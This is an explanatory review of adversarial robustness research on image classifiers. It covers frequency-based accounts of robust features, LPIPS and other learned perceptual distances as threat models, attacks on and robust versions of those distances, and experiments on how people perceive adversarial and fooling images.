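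Networks without adversarial training can also be vulnerable at low frequencies. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that an ordinary TinyImageNet network was much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations than to high-frequency ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a model that processes both images and text. Low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79% of 400 samples and high-frequency attacks on 82%.

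### Steering networks towards low frequencies

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to produce robustness by changing which frequencies a network uses. They added two penalties to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda_1\,\|g(x)-g(x^{\text{low}})\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\,\|g(x)-g(x^{\text{high}})\|_2^2 .$$

Here $g(x)$ is the network's list of class scores, $x^{\text{low}}$ is a copy of the image with only its low frequencies, and $x^{\text{high}}$ is a copy with only its high frequencies. The first penalty pushes the network to give the same scores whether or not the high frequencies are present.

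The table gives percentage accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with radius 0.03, using the best result from several cut-offs between low and high frequencies. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Small ImageNet has ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Low-frequency penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 12 |
| Small ImageNet | 0 | 36 |

Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. On SVHN, most of the useful information is at low frequencies, and an ordinary network is already insensitive to the highest ones. On CIFAR-10, the useful information covers the whole spectrum. When they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack with the low-frequency penalty reached as much as 11%. Even on SVHN, the result depended on the cut-off, and one cut-off gave no robustness.

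The penalty probably failed on CIFAR-10 partly because it uses only natural images, whose high frequencies are weak. A network can learn to ignore these weak frequencies and still react strongly to the high-frequency patterns an attacker adds. Removing high frequencies from the training images doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on such images, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies.

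When combined with adversarial training, a preference for high frequencies improved accuracy under attack as much as a preference for low frequencies did. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 55% accuracy under attack and 84% on unaltered images. Adding the high-frequency penalty raised accuracy under attack to 60% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The low-frequency penalty also raised accuracy under attack to 60%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79%.

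Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, likewise argue that adversarially trained networks neglect useful high-frequency information. They added a component that separates a network's internal responses into high- and low-frequency parts, processes the high-frequency part further and encourages the network to use it. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.7% to 53.8%. In a smaller network, accuracy was 46.3% using only the high-frequency part and 46.1% using only the low-frequency part.

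These last two figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The component separates the parts by giving more weight to responses where a high-pass filter reacts strongly, so the "high-frequency" part still contains low-frequency information. The extra layers may also account for some of the overall gain.

### Adversarial training at one frequency

For each of three datasets, Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks, each against adversarial perturbations at a single frequency, and then attacked every network at all 64 frequencies. Each network resisted attacks at the frequency it had trained on, even when that frequency was low. Adversarial training can evidently teach networks to resist low-frequency changes, although Yin and colleagues had suggested, from tests with random noise, that networks struggle to ignore them.

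Networks trained at middle or high frequencies resisted attacks over a wider range of frequencies than those trained at low ones. The frequencies were not perfectly separated, because the ℓ∞ attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's change, which spreads some of the perturbation to other frequencies.

Maiya and colleagues also trained networks against a mixture of low- and high-frequency perturbations and varied the weight on each. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, more weight on low frequencies generally increased robustness to ordinary attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply, because the networks had too little training against high-frequency attacks. Robustness on ImageNet also dropped sharply when low frequencies received 90% of the weight. The best frequencies to train against therefore depend on which frequencies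 the dataset's networks are vulnerable to.

### The band of frequencies that people use

People recognise the objects in most attacked images, so if low frequencies made features robust, one might expect people to rely on them. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They had 14 people and 76 networks sort grey, low-contrast ImageNet pictures into 16 classes. The researchers added random noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest), and found the noise level in each band that cut accuracy to 50%. A person or network depends on a band if even weak noise in it causes errors.

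People depended on a one-octave band of about 28 to 56 cycles per image. These are middle frequencies for a picture 224 pixels wide, which can hold up to 112 cycles, but they are too high for a CIFAR-10 picture, which can hold only 16.

The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. Subramanian and colleagues describe them as two to four times as wide as the human band, although the widest is about six times as wide. Noise at some frequencies therefore causes errors in networks while hardly affecting people.

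Adversarial training widened the band further. Among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ℓ2 training radius, those trained at larger radii were more robust and generally had wider bands. The width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing the band to human width might make networks more robust. Their adversarially trained networks showed the opposite relationship, but none of the networks they tested had a band that narrow.

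### Imposing a frequency preference

Shao and colleagues tested this suggestion. They first examined eleven networks from an earlier project: seven brain-aligned ones, each trained to match a different region of the human visual cortex, and four for comparison. To measure how much each network relied on a frequency band, they calculated the share of a successful attack's power in that band. Across the networks, the rank correlation between this share and robustness was 0.98 for the human band, 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, and −0.81 for the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles.

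They then trained new networks to prefer particular frequency bands. Each wave in an image has a strength and a phase, which is its position. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the phases outside the chosen band. This keeps the contrast at each frequency but destroys the shapes, so the network has to learn from the intact band. They trained five networks for each condition on 50 ImageNet classes and attacked them at ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 7/255.

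Attacks on the new networks confirmed that they relied more on the intended bands, but this did not reproduce the robustness of the brain-aligned networks:

- Networks steered towards the human band became less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger preference made them worse.
- Steering networks towards both the human band and the lowest frequencies gave a frequency profile similar to that of the brain-aligned networks. These networks were also less robust than ordinary ones.
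- Networks steered towards low frequencies were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Their frequency preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-aligned networks, but they gained less robustness.

In a further test, Shao and colleagues scrambled one band and left the rest of the image intact. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but less than scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Low frequencies therefore seem to contribute to robustness, but the human band does not seem to have a special role.

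Shao and colleagues suggest that their training taught networks which frequencies to use but not which features to extract from them. On this view, the features that brain-aligned networks learn are robust for some other reason and happen to lie at certain frequencies. However, the experiment changed only the training images, and building a frequency preference into the network itself might work better. Earlier researchers made networks somewhat more robust by placing a fixed blurring layer in front of them. Such a layer also changes the gradients that attacks follow, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real.

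### What frequency explains

The two-coefficient example in the previous section suggests why frequency is only a rough guide to robustness. The low-frequency coefficient withstood the usual attacks because its class means were far apart. A low-frequency coefficient with means as close together as the high-frequency coefficient's would be just as fragile. Low frequency often predicts robustness in natural images because low-frequency differences between classes tend to be larger, and the larger difference protects the feature.

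Many features also have no single frequency. *Natural Jammers* studied ImageNet pictures that an ordinary network gets wrong and a robust one gets right. Removing the high frequencies corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of them, but moving those high frequencies into other pictures produced the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. Both networks had classified the other pictures correctly, so those pictures may have been hard to disrupt. Still, the misleading effect seems to depend on how the fine detail lines up with the rest of the image.

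Even for single coefficients, the robustness ranking depends on the perturbation set. Suppose the adversary may change only low frequencies, by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3. On a 32 × 32 image, this allows a visible wave of shading whose peaks and troughs differ by about a quarter of the brightness range. The low-frequency coefficient is now the non-robust feature, because its accuracy falls from 97.7% to 15.9% while that of the high-frequency coefficient stays at 97.7%.

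Colour attacks resemble this adversary because they make large, smooth changes across the whole image. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compares networks trained against both ℓp and colour attacks on CIFAR-100. A network trained with RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but only 2.9% under a colour attack. A network trained with another method kept 4.7% under the ℓ∞ attack and 30.3% under the colour attack.

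Xie and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the conflict. A network separates classes by responding to a direction in which they differ. To ignore colour changes, it can use only the part of that direction that colour changes do not affect, and it must respond more strongly to that part to keep the classes equally well separated. If the direction lies at 45° to the space of colour changes, the response must be about 1.4 times as strong, so a small ℓ2 perturbation can do about 1.4 times as much damage.

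Frequency therefore does not determine whether a feature is robust, because robustness also depends on the threat model. The rule that low-frequency features are robust works best when classes differ more at low frequencies and the adversary can make changes of about the same size at every frequency. The usual ℓp balls meet the second condition, but low-frequency and colour attacks do not.

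## Learned perceptual distances as the threat model

Each perturbation set discussed so far leaves out some changes an adversary could make without people noticing, such as small rotations for an ℓp ball or faint noise for a set of rotations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed a single threat model that contains every change people cannot notice. Human perception would then determine which norms, radii and transformations to allow.

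### The set of unnoticeable changes

Let $d^*(x, x')$ measure how different two images look to people, and suppose people cannot tell the images apart when this distance is at most $\varepsilon^*$. The ideal perturbation set for an image contains every altered version within this threshold, which may vary from image to image. A change that people cannot notice does not affect what they think the image shows, so the original label stays correct.

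Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the set of perturbations bounded by a learned perceptual distance contains almost all of the usual ℓp and spatial sets. It excludes visible but harmless changes, such as a sticker on a road sign.

Nobody can run an attack with $d^*$ itself, because a person would have to compare images at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace it with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS compares the responses of an image-classification network to the two pictures. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position, one for each channel. The calculation has four steps:

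1. Run both images through the same network and record the responses of every layer.
2. At each position, scale the list of channel responses to Euclidean length 1, so that only the pattern across channels counts.
3. Divide each layer's responses by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the responses to an image $x$ into one long list, $\phi(x)$, and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

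$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

If the scaled responses of a five-layer network differ by 0.2 at every position, the distance is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.2^2}$, or about 0.45. The original version also weights the channels to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights because the distance matches human judgements well without them.

### Which features withstand an LPIPS adversary

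An LPIPS ball is an ℓ2 ball in the space of the network's responses. For small changes, the responses are roughly linear in the pixels, and the adversary's constraint becomes $\|J\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, where the matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each response changes with each pixel. From the best small step that Laidlaw and colleagues derive, the largest shift in a linear feature with weights $w$ is

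$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w^\top (J^\top J)^{-1} w} .$$

This expression replaces the dual norm. A feature is fragile if the adversary can shift it with changes that the LPIPS network barely responds to.

In the earlier example with two frequency coefficients, the high-frequency one was not robust under ℓ2, but the two were equally robust when the adversary could move each by half its standard deviation. An LPIPS ball of a suitable radius sets exactly that limit if the network responds to the two coefficients independently, and 20 times as strongly to the high-frequency one.

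The choice of network therefore affects which features count as robust. A feature that is a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi(x)$, with weights $a$, can shift by at most $\varepsilon\|a\|_2$. This bound applies to features that the LPIPS network already computes, whether or not people use them.

### Attacks and training with LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks for this threat model. The first adapts projected gradient descent so that each step has a fixed size in LPIPS instead of in pixels. The second, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, searches for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that maximises

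$$L(\tilde{x}, y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(\tilde{x},x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L$ measures how badly the classifier fails. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. If the result lies outside the ball, the attack increases $\lambda$ tenfold and tries again, for up to five rounds. It then moves any image that is still outside back in.

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS ball as the perturbation set. It generates training examples with a faster version of the second attack, and these examples sometimes fall outside the ball. One variant computes the distance with a separate network, AlexNet. The other computes it with the network being trained, so the perturbation set changes as the network learns.

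### A test with human viewers

To check whether LPIPS reflects what people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants saw either a photograph and an altered version or the same photograph twice. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them, and participants said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven types of attack at three sizes each. They called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time.

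The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated strongly with the attack's average LPIPS distance, with a correlation of 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even LPIPS with an untrained network correlated better than ℓ2 distance did.

This supports using LPIPS to compare types of attack. But the correlation is between averages, whereas a threat model requires a way to tell whether a particular change to a particular picture is noticeable. The attacks also aimed to fool a classifier, and none searched for pairs of images on which LPIPS and people disagree.

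### Accuracy against attacks unseen in training

The table shows percentage accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks. The radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for LPIPS. "Any" means the adversary may choose any of the four attacks listed before it. The last column uses the Lagrangian attack with AlexNet distances.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Deformation | Colour | Any | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
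| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

When the adversary could choose among the four attacks, the perceptually trained networks matched or beat the network trained on all four, even though they had trained on none of them. On 100 ImageNet classes, with JPEG attacks as a fifth choice, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

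Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring the attacks. Different types of attack had very different ℓp sizes but similar LPIPS distances, so a moderate LPIPS ball can cover all of them, while an ℓp ball would have to be huge.

However, both perceptually trained networks are much less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than the ℓ∞-trained network, and the one trained with AlexNet distances loses 15 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

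The results in the last column are a more serious problem for the proposal, because even the best network is less than 10% accurate against the LPIPS adversary. Perceptual training gives useful protection against several narrower sets, but little against the full set meant to replace them. The networks may have failed to learn features that survive such changes, or an LPIPS ball of this size may contain changes that people would notice.

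Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the LPIPS attack succeeded on nearly all the ImageNet images that were vulnerable to ℓ2 or deformation attacks. They take this as evidence that the LPIPS ball contains the other sets. But they counted vulnerable images, and the LPIPS attack may have altered those images differently than the other attacks did.

### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS uses a neural network, so an adversary can attack it too. This could cause two kinds of error:

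- An unnoticeable change may produce a large distance. The LPIPS ball then leaves the change out, and a feature can count as robust even though the change destroys it.
- Two images that look different may have a small distance. The ball may then include a change of class, as an ℓp ball does when its radius is too large.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured the first kind of error. They used 12,227 sets of small images, each containing an original and two distorted versions. In every set, all five human judges had agreed on which version was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer version slightly to make a distance measure rank it as further away than the other.

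One attack could change every pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Another changed a single pixel. SSIM is an older formula that compares local image statistics, and DISTS is another network-based distance. The next table, calculated from the reported counts, shows how often each measure still agreed with people.

| Distance | No attack (%) | Every value, slightly (%) | One pixel (%) |
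|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7 | 60.5 | 45.2 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 37.5 | 66.2 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4 | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 72.4 | 30.6 |

LPIPS matches human judgments most often before the attacks and least often after them. DISTS does much better than LPIPS under the first attack, so a network-based distance can be less fragile than LPIPS.

The failures also extend beyond a single network. Ghildyal and Liu combined deformation and noise to attack LPIPS, then tested the resulting images on 18 other distances, including LPIPS with other networks. The images reversed between 10% and 43% of the previously correct rankings.

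They judged whether the changes were noticeable by looking at the images and measuring average pixel error, but did not run a human study. A single altered pixel may be visible in a picture only 64 pixels wide, so the results for the first attack are stronger evidence.

DreamSim, a newer distance, has the same weakness. It joins the outputs of three large image networks into one list of numbers for each picture. The distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, which compares the lists' directions. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures was more similar to a third. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of these choices. Agreement fell to 46.3% after ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 to the third picture, and to 0.9% after changes of up to 2. Spread evenly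 over a 224 × 224 colour picture, a change of size 2 moves each value by about 1.3 grey levels.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, give an example of the second kind of error. They started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until CLIP, a model that matches images with text, produced almost the same output as it did for a real photograph. Across 100 photographs, the average cosine similarity between the two outputs was 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, but the resulting images looked like noise. When a different network, DINO, was used to compare the same pairs, the similarity was only 0.07.

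This result is for CLIP's final output. LPIPS also compares early layers, which keep more of the image's detail, so it may be harder to find images that look very different but have almost no LPIPS distance between them.

### Why a lower LPIPS value does not show that a change is invisible

Ordinary classifier attacks can also produce misleading LPIPS values. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, while cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it gave 0.074. An LPIPS radius of 0.07 would therefore include an attack at the average distance but exclude the harmless crop, even though some of the attacks were visible on close inspection.

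A large relative drop in LPIPS is also hard to interpret. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* kept the total ℓ1 budget fixed on ImageNet and limited how much any single value could change. For one attack, a limit of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68%, and the attack kept 95% of its original success rate. For another, a limit of 8/255 reduced the distance by 38%.

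These percentages compare two LPIPS values without relating either to the threshold at which people notice a change. A perturbation that starts at four times that threshold is still visible after a 68% reduction, and one that starts below it was already invisible.

The limit also replaces the perturbation's few strong dots with fainter noise across many more pixels. Which pattern is easier to notice may depend on the picture, but the study did not test this with viewers. It reports lower measured distortion and does not present this as evidence that people see no change.

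### Distances that resist attack

One response is to make the distance robust. Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from a network whose output never changes by more than the ℓ2 size of the change to its input. They trained it to imitate DreamSim and then tuned it on NIGHTS. If an adversary makes a change of ℓ2 size $t$ to an image, the image's LipSim distance to any other image changes by at most $t$.

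This gives a certificate for each NIGHTS choice. One version agreed with people on 82.9% of the choices. Its answers were both correct and certified on 66.4% of the choices at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. Even a change of 108/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, alters each value by less than a third of a grey level. LipSim distances lie between 0 and 2, so the general guarantee is trivially true for changes of size 2 or more.

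*R-LPIPS* (2023) instead applies adversarial training to LPIPS. Croce and colleagues likewise adversarially train a standard image network, usually CLIP, on ImageNet. One of their methods trains the network to match attacked images with the correct class names. The other trains it to keep its output for an attacked image close to the original network's output for the unaltered image. The distance between two images then depends on the cosine similarity between the trained network's outputs for them.

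The table shows the percentage of choices on NIGHTS for which each distance matches human judgement, from Croce and colleagues' own tests. The CLIP networks share one architecture, and the robust ones use the method with class names. The attacks alter the reference picture within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 3.

| Distance | How it was made robust | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
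|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Not made robust | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | ℓ∞ attacks | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim | ℓ2 limit built into the network | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| CLIP | Not made robust | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | ℓ∞ attacks, radius 4/255 | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | ℓ∞ attacks, radius 4/255 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images, but here it raised agreement with people by five percentage points without using any human similarity judgements. Croce and colleagues found gains for every architecture they tried. They suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and leaves those that carry more of an image's meaning.

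The results are much weaker on BAPPS, the dataset from which Ghildyal and Liu took their images. The best robust distances agreed with people on about 75% of unaltered examples, but none exceeded 31% under either attack, while guessing would give 50%. This matters for the threat model because the BAPPS task is to judge which of two distorted copies is closer to an original, whereas the pictures in NIGHTS are plainly different. Good performance on NIGHTS therefore does not show that a distance can detect barely noticeable changes.

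How well a learned distance agrees with people also depends on the type of image. On textures, *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) found that DreamSim was more consistent than LPIPS and DISTS at giving two pieces of the same texture a smaller distance than a real piece and a generated one.

### The norm behind the robust distance

All three robust distances depend on a norm. LipSim uses ℓ2, while R-LPIPS and the robust CLIP distances use ℓ∞ attacks. A researcher who uses one of them as a threat model doesn't have to choose a norm for the classifier, but still relies on the norm chosen for the distance.

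That earlier choice may matter less, because a norm ball used to train a distance only needs to contain changes that should make almost no difference, not every unnoticeable change. The network can then learn to compare images in other ways. There is some evidence for this on NIGHTS, where training the robust CLIP distances with ℓ∞ attacks also protected them against ℓ2 attacks.

Networks adversarially trained under different norms can learn different features. A distance trained against ℓ1 attacks might therefore respond to different changes than one trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and different classifier features would then count as robust. Croce and colleagues trained their own models at only one ℓ∞ radius, so their results cannot show how much the choice of norm matters. A direct test would be to train the same network under several norms, use each resulting distance as a threat model, and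 check whether the same classifier features remain robust.

The robust CLIP distances also measure something different from what people can notice. When Croce and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the robust networks' outputs, the original objects appeared but were sometimes shifted or mirrored. People can easily see that a picture has been mirrored. A threat model based on such a distance therefore allows some visible, content-preserving changes that Laidlaw and colleagues' ideal set would exclude.

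## Human vision as the standard for robust features

Learned distances only imitate human judgement, so their failures don't rule out a definition based on human judgement itself. Such a definition could count a feature as robust if it survives every change that doesn't affect how people see the image. Researchers would still have to choose a threat model, though, unless people react to a given change the same way however they are tested. Experiments that show people adversarial images have measured how far this is true.

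### Small changes that shift people's choices

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs altered by ℓ∞ attacks on groups of networks. In the first experiment, 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise patterns. They then chose between the true class and the class the attack aimed at, such as dog and cat. The attack radius was 32/255, eight times the usual radius for ImageNet. As a control, other pictures had the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its size but largely stops it from fooling networks. Participants' error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real attack than with the control.

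At this radius, the perturbation may hide parts of the object. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the effect, because 50 people with unlimited time also made more errors on attacked images of cats and dogs (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%).

Three further experiments used radii of only 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, with about 390 participants each. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a named class. The experiments differed in what they compared:

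- One version looked more like its true class to the networks, and the other looked less like it.
- One version carried an attack towards a wrong class, and the other carried the mirror image of the same perturbation.
- The two versions carried attacks towards two different wrong classes, and the question alternated between those classes.

In all three experiments, people's choices shifted in the direction the networks predicted, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points on average. In the third experiment at radius 2, people chose the version that matched the attack on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to create the attack did so on 85.3%. General distortion cannot explain this result, because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures when the question changed. But some of the questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

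When people named single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at radius 16. How cat-like a picture looks to someone is a feature in the formal sense, and the attack changes its value slightly. A side-by-side comparison can detect a slight change because the two versions otherwise look the same, but naming detects only a change large enough to produce a different answer. People's categories therefore remain robust at these radii under the standard definition. The 52% result shows that people respond weakly to patterns that largely determine networks' decisions.

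### Stronger effects from robust networks

Veerabadran and colleagues attacked networks that had not been adversarially trained, and such attacks may miss the changes that affect people most. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. They recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine animal categories it belonged to. They used responses to simple shapes to estimate how often each person answered carelessly, then corrected the results for this.

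The alterations to the 224 × 224 colour pictures had an ℓ2 size of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising objects. Attacks on the ordinary network also had little effect on people. With attacks on a network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same ℓ2 limit, had no such effect.

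The size of an alteration is therefore a poor guide to its effect on people. Changing every value in Veerabadran and colleagues' 256 × 256 pictures by the ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 28, yet people rarely misnamed those pictures. The attacks on robust networks affected people far more at almost the same ℓ2 size.

People may not have made mistakes in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. The perturbation budget was ten times the network's training radius, and smaller ℓ2 changes can turn one object into another. If human judgement defines the true label, a picture that most people call a dog is a dog, so the majority cannot be wrong. Gaziv and colleagues found similar effects at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so many of the pictures probably did change class, even if careful viewing sets the true label and brief viewing is the test.

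The experiment also shows why estimates of human robustness are only upper limits. Researchers cannot calculate gradients through a person's visual system, so they have to use attacks computed on networks, and a better network may reveal new weaknesses. The robust network lost as much accuracy as people did from changes only about half as large.

### Pictures that only networks can read

"Fooling images" are adversarial images made without starting from a photograph. They look like abstract patterns or television static, but a network assigns them to a class with high confidence. They test whether a pattern that is enough for a network to assign a class also means something to people.

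In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued that people can often tell how a network will label an adversarial image. They showed 200 people 48 fooling images and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess which of two labels the network had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Most participants also beat chance when they had 48 labels to choose from, even when they were just asked "What is this?"

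Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting participants who beat chance exaggerates how often people agree with the network. With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant who matches the network on two images counts as agreeing with it. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree. None of the 335 real participants matched the network on half of the images.

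In one of their new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the images and offered participants four labels for each, picked either at random or to fit the image's obvious features. For example, an orange curve that the network called a volcano could also suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The table gives participants' average agreement with the network.

| Images and labels | Chance (%) | Agreement (%) |
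|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone, 2 labels | 50 | 74.2 |
| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Ten of these images, 4 random labels | 25 | 49.8 |
| The same ten images, 4 plausible labels | 25 | 28.5 |

People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels. When Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images to fool two ImageNet networks, people agreed with the networks' labels only at chance level, and agreement was not significantly higher for any single image. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people to interpret.

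These results concern ordinary networks, and fooling images are not slightly altered photographs. The results show that networks use patterns that people ignore, but they do not show how robust the features that people use are.

### Why robust networks' features often look meaningful

Adversarial training makes a network's features look more familiar to people. For example, changing a picture's pixels in the direction that raises a class score fastest (the score's gradient) makes the picture resemble that class if the network was adversarially trained. With an ordinary network, the result is a grainy version of the original picture.

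Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an image. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have aligned gradients and found that the networks became more robust.

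Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Let $g$ be the gradient at an image and $g_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that points away from this surface. A tiny random change $u$ shifts the score by $g \cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of $u$ that leaves the surface, then

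$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u_{\text{off}})^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)^2\big]} = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} .$$

If the network hardly responds to changes that move an image off the surface, this ratio is small and the gradient lies almost entirely along the surface, so following it leads towards other natural-looking images.

Robust training encourages a network's gradients to align with the surface of natural images because the network must respond to some changes along that surface to tell the classes apart. Responding to changes that leave the surface does not help it classify the training images, so training can remove that sensitivity with little loss of accuracy. The argument applies to any of the usual norm balls, since they all contain changes that leave the surface. By the same reasoning, training only against small rotations and shifts would do little to align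 the network's gradients, because those changes mostly turn natural images into other natural images.

The radius also matters. Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several robust methods, including ℓ2 adversarial training, and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model. As the robust training got stronger, alignment rose and then fell. The most strongly trained networks had become less sensitive to changes along the surface, and their accuracy dropped steeply. The comparison used LPIPS rather than human ratings, so it has that distance's weaknesses.

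### What robust networks ignore

A gradient shows what a network responds to, but not what it ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested what networks ignore using model metamers, which are different images that produce almost the same responses at one stage of a network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the responses matched those to a photograph, much as Ilyas and colleagues built their robust dataset. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to recognise the object in the adjusted image.

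About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 classes. For ordinary networks, metamers from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people classified them little better than chance. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

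Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, not statistically significant). Robust training teaches a network to keep its answer under small changes that people disregard, but the network can still keep its answer under large changes that matter to people. Invariance-based adversarial examples show the same failure with smaller changes. Networks also tended to misclassify other networks' metamers when people could not recognise them, so much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network.

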